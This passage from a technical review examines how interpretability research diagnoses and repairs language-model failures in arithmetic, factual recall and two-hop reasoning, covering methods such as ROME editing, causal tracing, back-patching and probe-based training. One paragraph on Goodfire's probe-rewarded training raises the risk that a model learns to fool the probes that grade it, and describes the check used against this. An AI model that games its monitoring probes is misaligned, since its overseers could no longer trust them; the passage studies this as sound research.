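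These figures are much better than those for any edit to a model's existing arithmetic, but they apply to a narrow range of prompts. The addition problems all had the form "What is a + b? Reply with only the final number." The addition modules are also known to sometimes fail when a carry has to pass through five to eight consecutive columns that each add up to 9. A natural test would be 123,456,789 + 876,543,211, where the carry passes through eight such columns to give exactly one billion. Random test problems rarely contain such runs, so a perfect score on them isn't the proof for every input that Somani asks for.

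### Whether the understanding came too late

As with letter counting, general methods mostly came first. The reasoning model o1-preview dates from 2024, while FoNE and the running-sum objective appeared in 2025. A current assistant can usually multiply correctly by writing out the steps or using a calculator, and neither method depended on the discovery of helices or Fourier features.

Kreitner and colleagues call both remedies "crutches". Their strongest argument is inefficiency. A model that spends thousands of tokens on one division can't do many of them in a longer problem, and one that calls a calculator has to wait for the result. Neither remedy helps when the model needs a quantity partway through a single pass, before it has written anything. Even frontier models have this problem, since they fail at five-digit multiplication without written steps. It matters more for small models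 and for tables containing thousands of numbers.

So far, though, interpretability has contributed little to closing the gap. FoNE is the best example of an internal finding turned into a general design, but it works best for addition, which leading models already do almost perfectly, and is weak at multiplication, where they need the most help. BitTokens and the hand-written modules do better on multiplication, but both rely mainly on known algorithms. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent did have to find out how the model represents digits before it could connect a circuit to them. Interpretability may be more useful in arithmetic for this purpose than for explaining why the model's own method fails.

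## Failures to recall a fact

A model can work out 36 + 59 without having seen that sum before, but to say who owns Beats Music, it must have learned the fact in training and be able to recall it. If it names the wrong owner, the fact may be missing from its weights, or the model may have stored the fact but made an error while computing the answer.

### How a model recalls who owns Beats Music

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model answered correctly. They illustrate recall with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

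First, early MLP layers add information about the company at "Music", the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to list the 50 top-scoring tokens at this position, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers lowered the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. A token can attend only to earlier ones, so the model adds this information at "Music" without using the words that follow.

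Next, information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the final position, where attention heads use it to extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music". Geva and colleagues established this order by stopping the final position from attending to other words, a few layers at a time. In earlier layers, blocking attention to the words outside the subject's name cut the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, while in the middle and upper layers, blocking attention to the name itself cut it by up to 60%.

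The attention heads do more than copy the strongest item in the subject's vector, since the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector just before extraction. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer then produced an update that ranked the right answer first. MLP layers did the same in 31.3% of prompts, so attention layers aren't the only ones that can extract the answer.

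*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar path in Gemma 2. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models rely more on attention and less on early MLPs than GPT models do, so an engineer would need to check the path in the failing model.

### Missing facts and facts the model can't reach

Recall of Beats Music's owner could fail in four ways:

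- The weights may not contain the fact.
- They may contain it, but the model may fail to extract "Apple".
- The model may extract "Apple", but another company may end up with a higher score.
- If the prompt names a company that doesn't exist, the model may treat the name as familiar and invent an owner.

A wrong answer looks much the same whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but can't recall it. To tell these cases apart, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To test storage, they gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the direction in which the passage states the fact and two in reverse.

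Frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Most failures on this test were therefore failures of retrieval.

The two tests aren't equally strict, however. A fact counts as stored if the model usually gets either of the two storage tasks right, but as known only if it usually gets all four questions right. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would fail at least one question on 28% of facts, so the recall figures may overstate how often a single question goes wrong. Wikipedia is also likely to be in any model's training data, so facts from a company's internal documents would be missing far more often.

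Models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, within a few percentage points, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Models also did worse on reverse questions, such as "Which streaming company did Apple buy in 2014?", though not when choosing from a list of answers. The recall path may explain this difference, because "Beats Music" in a prompt triggers the lookup that yields "Apple", while a prompt that mentions only Apple starts from a different vector. A multiple-choice question puts "Beats Music" back into the prompt. Calderon and colleagues measured answers but not activations, so this explanation still needs an internal test.

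Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. As with arithmetic, a general method fixes many of these failures without anyone locating the fault. (Questions that need two facts add another step where recall can fail.)

### Names the model wrongly treats as familiar

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study how Gemma 2 distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for one group. For example, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best features separated known from unknown names across all four categories.

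These features affect whether the model answers. Adding the "unknown" feature to the activations of the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it refuse nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector, so this result alone doesn't show what the feature normally does. Refusals also fell sharply when the experimenters altered the weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, which is more convincing evidence. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

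The "unknown" feature also interferes with the recall path. Adding it reduced the extraction heads' attention to the name, even for names the model had learned. If the feature wrongly activated on "Beats Music", the model might fail to extract "Apple" even though its weights contain the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. As a result, the model can invent an answer when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Making the model better at recognizing names wouldn't prevent this error, because it already recognizes the name.

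A model's activations also partly predict whether a particular answer will be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that is active on text about undisclosed or unknown things. The feature's strength just before the model answered separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This signal is too weak to rely on, but it shows that the model often answers even when its activations indicate that the answer may be wrong.

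### Rewriting a stored fact

The most influential attempt to repair facts directly comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who also ran the Space Needle experiment. Their method there, causal tracing, hides the subject's name with noise and then restores one activation at a time. For Beats Music, the effect of restoring an activation is

P("Apple" with noise and the restored activation) − P("Apple" with noise)

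Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts when the model processes the end of the name.

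Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one such MLP, *W*, as a lookup table. A key vector *k* represents the subject, and *Wk* is the information the MLP returns. Suppose an engineer wants the model to say that Sony owns Beats Music. ROME finds the key *k\** by averaging the MLP's internal activations at "Music" over about 50 short texts ending in "Beats Music". It then searches for an output *v\** that makes the model continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Sony". A penalty discourages any *v\** that also changes how the model continues "Beats Music is a", since the company should remain a music service.

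The new matrix has to return *v\** for *k\** and change as little as possible for other keys. The solution is

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

*C*, which is estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by *k\** gives exactly *v\**. For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if the two keys have little in common. "Beats Electronics" may well have a key close to that of "Beats Music", so the edit is more likely to affect it than an unrelated company. The update is one column multiplied by one row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this form can reveal which layer someone has edited.

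Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, since the model couldn't already believe them. They checked whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether this held when they reworded the prompt, and whether similar subjects kept their correct answers. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred after rewording | Similar subjects unaffected |
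|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND (a network trained to make edits) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that handled rewording well without badly damaging the model's answers about similar subjects. It lowered the scores for those answers by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. These scores compare only two candidate answers, so an edit that made the model prefer a third, wrong answer wouldn't necessarily lower them.

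A test on another dataset more closely resembles a repair. Before editing, GPT-2 XL got 22.2% of the dataset's factual statements right. After ROME edited each fact, the model got 99.8% right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. Meng and colleagues warn that unrelated facts are a poor test for damage because damage is more likely among related subjects.

An edit also doesn't update everything that follows from the new fact. After one edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model made up details to fit, writing that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Edits work in only one direction, so a model edited to say that Sony owns Beats Music might still not name Beats when asked what Sony owns.

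Repeated edits are riskier because each update guarantees the output only for its own key. A second edit to the same matrix can shift the first one's answer, and over a thousand edits these shifts could accumulate. Meng and colleagues say that ROME edits one fact at a time and isn't meant as a practical method for large-scale training. Their follow-up method, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

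### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME seemed to show that finding where a model stores a fact tells engineers where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, the paper compared the effect of causal tracing at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer.

The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Editing the layers that ROME and MEMIT target still worked for many facts that tracing had placed in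 other layers.

Causal tracing may have explained little of the variation in editing success because there was little variation to explain. ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, so the high figure for choice of layer may mostly reflect the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on reworded prompts and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

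Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing tests where a change can override it. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. This departs less from the original work than it first appears to, since Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. Averaging traces over many facts still seems useful, because it pointed to the end of the subject's name and to a range of layers where edits generalize well. Using a trace of one fact to choose the layer for editing that fact did not work.

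Some later users of ROME do no tracing of their own. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, edited moral judgements by applying ROME at the default layer in its software.

If an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute, a model can give a wrong answer while still storing the right one. This shows that a stored fact can be overridden in a deliberately altered model, but it is much weaker evidence that overriding causes ordinary factual errors. An edit can also succeed away from where the model stores the fact, so a successful repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

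*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts methods like ROME among the field's best-validated practical results, but describes such targeted repairs in general as "not yet fully practical".

### Training a model to admit what it doesn't know

Developers can also train a model to decline when it would otherwise guess. Ferrando and colleagues cite the Gemma 2 technical report, in which Google reports that training examples encouraging such refusals improved factual accuracy. They also cite documentation of similar training for Llama 3.1. Their features came from the base version of Gemma 2, before chat training, but also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training connected refusals to a recognition signal the model already had, without anyone needing to find that signal first.

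In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, used a model's internal signals directly in training. They started with long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT to questions on subjects such as law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them by web search. The researchers used these labels to train probes on Gemma's activations to find claims and estimate whether each was false.

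When the probes flag a claim, Gemma has to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, score the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards the good ones. A model trained against a probe might learn to fool it, so Prasad and colleagues ran these two probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. After training, the probes selected equally good corrections whether they ran on the original model or the trained one, which suggests that Gemma hadn't learned to fool them.

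The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place, and 13 came from resolving the flagged errors. The other 35 came from inserting withdrawals and corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. For these figures, the system generated 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one.

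As a baseline, untrained Gemma was given the same probes to flag claims, and its responses were inserted as it wrote. Its reduction was comparable to the 31% that the trained model achieved without insertion, so about half of the headline gain could be achieved without reinforcement learning. The probes were also useful for choosing among 256 responses. They picked successful ones nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did when asked to grade its own responses in words.

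The system is better at withdrawing claims than at recalling facts. It caught 56% of the false claims, corrected 22% of those it caught, and properly withdrew 36%. Overall, it replaced about one false claim in eight with a correct one.

Training had little effect on most standard benchmark scores, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Some of the other benchmarks are weak checks, because the original Gemma scored far lower in this setup than Google reports (23.3 against 83.8 on one mathematics test). The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't improve just by saying less. With corrections inserted, the number of claims per answer fell to 59.1.

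All these results come from Goodfire's own evaluation, which used the same grader, Gemini, and nearly the same prompts as the training data. If Gemini consistently marks a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes will learn to do the same, and the evaluation won't count it as an error. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk. A stronger check would use human experts or a grader that wasn't used in training.

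### Looking the fact up instead

A common alternative is to search a collection of documents and put the relevant passages into the prompt. If one of them says that Apple owns Beats Music, the model only has to find "Apple" in the text. This can supply facts that were never in the weights, and should also help when the model has stored a fact but can't recall it. When a company's owner changes, someone can correct the document without risking the model's answers about other companies.

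Retrieval can fail because the search returns the wrong passage, or because the model answers from what it learned in training even when given the right one. It also takes time and money for every question. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to compute the rewards for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for their probes. But the probes learned to identify false claims from labels that Gemini produced with web search, so they are an approximation of looking things up.

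When a fact can be looked up, retrieval is usually the better repair, because it supplies the right answer, while a probe can only indicate that the model's answer is doubtful. Internal signals could still help decide when to search. For example, if a model recognizes Beats Music and probes detect no uncertainty about who owns it, the model could answer immediately and look up only claims where the probes do detect uncertainty.

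## Failures to combine two known facts

A model can recall two facts separately and still fail a question that needs both. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is called the bridge entity because he connects the two facts without appearing in the prompt. If the model answers without first writing "John Lennon", it has to find and use the bridge entity within its activations. Researchers call this latent two-hop reasoning.

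In Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. When they replaced the model's Texas features with California features, it stopped answering "Austin". A model that had only linked Dallas to Austin would probably have kept giving that answer, so Claude was using Texas as an intermediate step, at least in part.

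Models often fail at this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain two, three or four facts. The model answered 1,214 questions correctly and failed 1,294 others even though it knew every fact they required:

| Facts needed | Right | Wrong despite knowing every fact | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 609 | 420 | 40.8% |
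| 3 | 330 | 477 | 59.1% |
| 4 | 275 | 397 | 59.1% |

### Answers that stop halfway

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, classified the errors that Llama 2 7B made in 200 two-hop examples. The most common error, at 36%, was to answer with the bridge. For example, the model output "France" when asked for the head of state of the country where ORLAN holds citizenship. In another 12%, it took a shortcut that skipped the bridge. When asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, it output Italy instead of the expected answer, England.

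In 14% of cases the model seemed to have the bridge but misapplied the second relation, naming Los Angeles or New York instead of the capital of the United States. In 15% the model seemed to lose the bridge. The remaining errors, nearly a quarter, fit none of these types.

Li and colleagues then used the logit lens on one example of each type. The bridge was weak in the ORLAN example, appeared only in the last layer when the model named the wrong city, and never appeared in the example where it seemed lost. One example of each type can't show that every error of that type has the same cause. The evidence that the bridge matters in general is better. When the researchers removed it from the last token's vector in roughly layers 15 to 20, the right answer became less likely, while removing random tokens had almost no effect.

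### How the second lookup can come too late

When a prompt names John Lennon, early MLP layers can add facts about him to the vector at the last token of his name. In the "Imagine" prompt, those layers first have to identify Lennon from the song. By the time the vector represents him, it has already passed some of the layers that could have supplied his wife's name. A later layer then has to look up her name, and that layer may not store the fact.

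Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) propose this diagnosis in *Hopping Too Late*. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and tested six Llama and Pythia models. They first removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". This excluded 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. They then used Patchscopes to read what the vectors encoded.

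Researchers detected the bridge at the equivalent of the "Imagine" position in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The rate was often nearly as high when the model answered wrongly. The final answer appeared later, at the last token. So the model usually found the bridge before the answer, and many failures happened after it had found the bridge.

The evidence that the bridge arrives late in the failures is less clear. In Llama 3 8B, as the diagnosis predicts, it first appeared later when the model answered incorrectly (on average at layer 11.9 of 32) than when it answered correctly (layer 8.9). But the difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

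Biran and colleagues also report that information tends to leave the first position sooner in questions the model gets wrong, perhaps before the bridge is ready. In one test, they stopped the last token from attending to that position. They counted an effect on correctly answered questions only if the model no longer gave the right answer, but counted any change in the text for failed questions. The looser criterion could by itself make the information seem to leave earlier.

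### Back-patching

Their main test lets the model's earlier layers use information computed in later ones. They run the prompt once and record the vector at a chosen position in a late layer. Then they run the same prompt again and, at an earlier layer, replace the vector at that position with the recorded one. The model finishes the run and writes an answer. If layer 20 represents Lennon and the experimenters put its vector back at layer 5, the layers above 5 can look up facts about him. The test doesn't require the experimenters to identify the bridge entity for the model or change its weights.

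Biran and colleagues tried this on questions that each model had answered wrongly although it knew both facts. They patched either the last token of the first subject ("Imagine") or the last token of the whole prompt:

| Model | Fixed by patching the subject | Fixed by patching the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 47.2% |
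| Llama 3 70B | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2% | 61.8% |

These fix rates are upper bounds, because a question counts as fixed if *any* pair of layers gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and the 80-layer Llama 3 70B has 3,160. If each of 496 pairs independently had a 0.1% chance of giving the right answer by accident, 39% of questions would count as fixed. Neighbouring pairs surely behave alike, so accidental fixes will be fewer than that. The successes also clustered in particular layers, which suggests a real effect. Still, patching in random vectors the same number of times would show how much of the fix rate comes from having many tries.

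The paper also reports that 100% of the correctly answered questions stayed correct. This uses the same test, so a question counts if at least one pair of layers leaves its answer correct. An engineer who chose a single pair could break anywhere from none to a very large share of these answers, depending on the pair. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical method, since they don't know in advance which pair will work.

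### Repairs that need to know the bridge

Patchscopes describes a more manual attempt to repair the same failure. For the prompt "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", the researchers took the vector at the end of the prompt, which should encode the bridge, Microsoft, and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". The rest of the model could then handle the second step as a simple question about Microsoft.

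The experiment started with 1,104 questions, but Vicuna 13B knew both facts for only 46 of them. On those 46, the reroute raised accuracy from 19.6% (9 correct answers) to 50% (23). Asking the model to think step by step gave 35.7%. But the reroute could use whichever pair of layers worked best for each question, while the step-by-step version had to reach its answer within 20 tokens, which is hardly enough to write out the steps. The step-by-step baseline also probably used a slightly different set of questions, since 35.7% of 46 isn't a whole number.

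Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, supplied the bridge as words. To help GPT-2 complete "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", they added the tokens of "The Great Barrier Reef" to the output of an attention layer:

a_new = a + τ × (sum of the unembedding vectors of the bridge's tokens)

Here *a* is the layer's original output and τ sets the strength of the injection. In GPT-2 Small, the injection raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. Injecting common but irrelevant words usually lowered the probability of the right answer, so the effect depends on what is injected.

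The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 424%, is a relative change in probability and doesn't measure accuracy. On the larger of the two test sets, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer an average probability of 0.086%, which a 424% increase would raise to about 0.45%. The average was even lower, 0.07%, when the prompt named the bridge, so the model seems not to have stored the second fact for most of this test set. The smaller set of 106 handwritten prompts is a fairer test, since naming the bridge there raised the average probability from 8.7% to 15.7%. Sakarvadia (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, later extended the method to GPT-Neo and GPT-J and reports the same maximum increase.

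Li and colleagues instead changed the weights with a method called CREME. It uses the same kind of update as ROME but applies it to an attention layer's output matrix. They run the model on "The nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin is" and record what enters the matrix at the last token. Then they run it on the equivalent prompt about Edgar Allan Poe, Dupin's creator, and record what comes out. The edit makes the matrix turn the recorded input into the recorded output, so the model should continue as if the first prompt had named Poe.

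One edit can carry over to other questions with the same bridge. After it, Llama 2 7B also said that Dupin's creator died in Baltimore, where it had previously said Paris. To compare methods, Li and colleagues counted how often the model gave the right answer a higher probability than its original wrong one:

| Method, on Llama 2 7B | Original question | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59.5% | 35.7% |
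| Patchscopes reroute | 53.0% | not tested |
| Memory injection | 63.0% | 40.3% |
| CREME | 87.5% | 52.9% |

CREME did best by a wide margin. In the first row, the unrepaired model already preferred the right answer in 59.5% of cases, even though the questions were chosen because it had failed them. This is probably because failures were selected using full questions, while repairs were measured on unfinished sentences. Many of the failures may therefore have come partly from the wording.

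CREME also raised the probability of the edited answer on unrelated questions by an average of 86%, from an initial 0.3%, compared with 2,672% for memory injection. A rise from such a low base may not change any answers, but the measure doesn't include the correct answers to those questions, so it can't be used to calculate how often editing makes a correct answer wrong.

All three repairs require information that an ordinary user either lacks or could use to get the answer without the repair. Memory injection and CREME require someone to know the bridge, and anyone who knows that Poe created Dupin can ask about Poe directly. The reroute only requires someone to know where to split the question, but a user who knows that can ask the two parts in turn.

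### Learning when to patch

In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this dependence. They always copied from layer 15 back to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, and trained a classifier to choose which token positions to copy. On 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, accuracy rose from 18.45% to 23.63%. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 27.44%.

The gain is about 53 questions. If the method broke no correct answers, it fixed 6% of the wrong ones, far below the 42% that back-patching reached in the same model when the layers could be chosen freely. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Jan and colleagues didn't limit their test to facts the model knew. But 6% looks like a more realistic estimate of what back-patching can do when someone has to choose the layers beforehand. It may be too high, since the classifier's training samples also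 came from 1,024 MuSiQue prompts, and the paper doesn't describe a separate test set.

The classifier patched all but one or two positions in each prompt, so the method effectively runs the layers between 8 and 15 twice. The positions it skipped were mostly start markers and full stops.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

The "hopping too late" diagnosis assumes that the model works in order, finding the bridge first and then the answer. Liu and colleagues challenge this with longer questions. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the layer where Patchscopes could first read the first bridge, at the subject, with the layer where it could first read the final answer, at the last token. They used only questions the model answered correctly:

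| Facts needed | First bridge appears (average layer) | Final answer appears (average layer) | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. A strictly sequential model couldn't produce it, because such a model would have to find the bridge before looking up the answer. The last column shows inversion in more than a third of individual two-hop cases, although Liu and colleagues say it doesn't occur on two-hop questions, which is true only of the averages.

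Some of this could be noise. Patchscopes often produces random text from early layers, and that text can easily contain a common country or city that happens to be the answer. The researchers tried to control for this by discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, and the four-hop inversion in Llama remained. In GPT-J, however, the average order stayed as expected even with four facts. The last column also covers only questions where both items could be read, which was 116 of the 275 four-hop questions.

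To explain the pattern, they propose that models recall broadly and then select. Early MLP layers bring up many related facts at every token, including possible answers suggested by the wording around the last token. Later attention layers then extract the one that fits. A prompt about the spouse of a performer might bring up several famous spouses before the model has settled on Lennon. On this account, a simplified version of the chance of a right answer is

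P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n + P(direct) × p_direct

where P(stepwise) and P(direct) are the probabilities of the two routes, each *p* in the chain is the chance that one step works, and p_direct is the chance that direct recall gives the right answer. If every step worked 80% of the time, a chain of two would succeed 64% of the time and a chain of four only 41%. Direct recall should therefore matter more as questions get longer.

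Llama's results on MQuAKE fit this loosely. If all steps were equally reliable, its two-hop score would imply a 77% success rate per step. At that rate it would get 35% of four-hop questions right, and it got 41%. But the four-hop questions may use easier facts or have fewer plausible answers.

The causal evidence for the direct route is mixed. Disturbing the early activations at the last few tokens hurt GPT-J more than disturbing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of facts. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the last tokens had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject. The early answer is therefore easiest to find in Llama 3 8B, even though that model seems to depend on it less than GPT-J does.

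This account also offers another reason why back-patching works. Putting a later vector into an early layer would give that layer richer context, making it more likely to recall facts related to the answer. The model would then benefit from better recall in general, not from a second chance to look up Lennon. Both explanations predict that back-patching should help, so its success alone doesn't show which is right. Researchers could test them by checking whether the fixes are concentrated in questions where Patchscopes finds the bridge late. "Hopping too late" predicts that they should be, while broad recall could help even where the bridge never becomes readable.

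Liu and colleagues attribute failures to too little recall in early layers or too little extraction in later ones. Nearly any failure fits that description, so it helps an engineer less than the claim that a particular fact is missing from the later layers. For two-hop questions, the Dallas experiment and Li and colleagues' removal of the bridge both suggest that models often go through the bridge. They probably also use a direct route, and the balance between the two seems to vary with the model and the length of the question.

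### Running the same layers twice

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch to test more directly whether later layers lack the second fact. They invented 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities and taught an eight-layer model all of them individually. They also trained it on two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, and kept the other 5% out of those questions.

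The design follows 2024 work by Wang and colleagues on grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and learns to generalise only much later. Here too, the model could answer new two-hop questions only after long training. It could do so even when it had seen the *first* fact only by itself, but when it had seen the *second* fact only by itself, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained.

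Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look the fact up. As evidence, they found that a linear formula could predict the last layer's vector from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. This makes the "too late" diagnosis more precise. The lower layers found the bridge reliably, but the upper layers had no usable copy of the second fact.

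Their repair is to make the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the model runs the same four layers twice. Any fact available in the first pass is then available in the second. Accuracy on the questions that the standard model couldn't learn rose well above chance:

| Looped model and training data | Second fact seen only by itself | Both facts seen only by themselves |
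|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata text | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata text | 74% | 62% |

Looping also changes how the model represents the bridge. In the standard model, the layer 5 vector for the bridge had a cosine similarity of about zero with the layer 1 vector for the same entity when the prompt named it. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. This may explain why patching a finished model is so unreliable. Its early layers have learned to process named entities, and a vector from layer 15 may be in a form they can't use.

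This is one of the better examples of an internal diagnosis leading to a repair, since it identifies what the upper layers lack and then supplies it. But developers have to choose the looped design before training, so it can't fix an existing model. The experiments also used small models. Another option is to train a model's hidden reasoning directly. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that its training method roughly matches written reasoning on two-hop questions while running faster. It also reports beating other methods that don't write out their reasoning by more than 7 percentage points on one version of the test and 20 on another.

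### Writing the bridge down

The simplest repair is to let the model write "John Lennon" before it answers, which takes only a few extra tokens. The name then becomes part of the text, and the model can look up his wife from the first layer onwards, as it would for any single fact. This works whichever explanation of the failure is right. It also beat Auto-Patching on the same questions, and Biran and colleagues expect it to be far more effective than back-patching when the only goal is correct answers.

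When models don't write out intermediate steps, results vary greatly between them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on what the researchers consider about the simplest possible two-hop question. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said who was born in the same year as whom, so the models didn't have to recall anything. Guessing would score 33.3%. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. None of the architectural variants they tried made the models reliable.

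Frontier models do much better. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how many steps in a chain they can follow without writing anything down, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 had a normalised accuracy above 50% on chains of five or six steps. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that larger models and better training have already reduced the problem considerably, without activation patching.

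## Finding what fine-tuning broke by comparing two models

Some capability failures appear only after a developer changes a model that used to work. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a company's support conversations. The model gets better at the target task but can get worse at arithmetic or stop recalling certain facts. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. In this case, unlike the earlier ones, an engineer has a working version of the same model and can compare its internals with those of the broken one. This comparison is called model diffing.

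Before looking for the cause, it helps to know whether fine-tuning erased the ability or only stopped the model from using it. An erased ability has to be taught again, but one the model has only stopped using may come back after a few examples or a small edit.

### Erased or only hidden

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two cases using invented people. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

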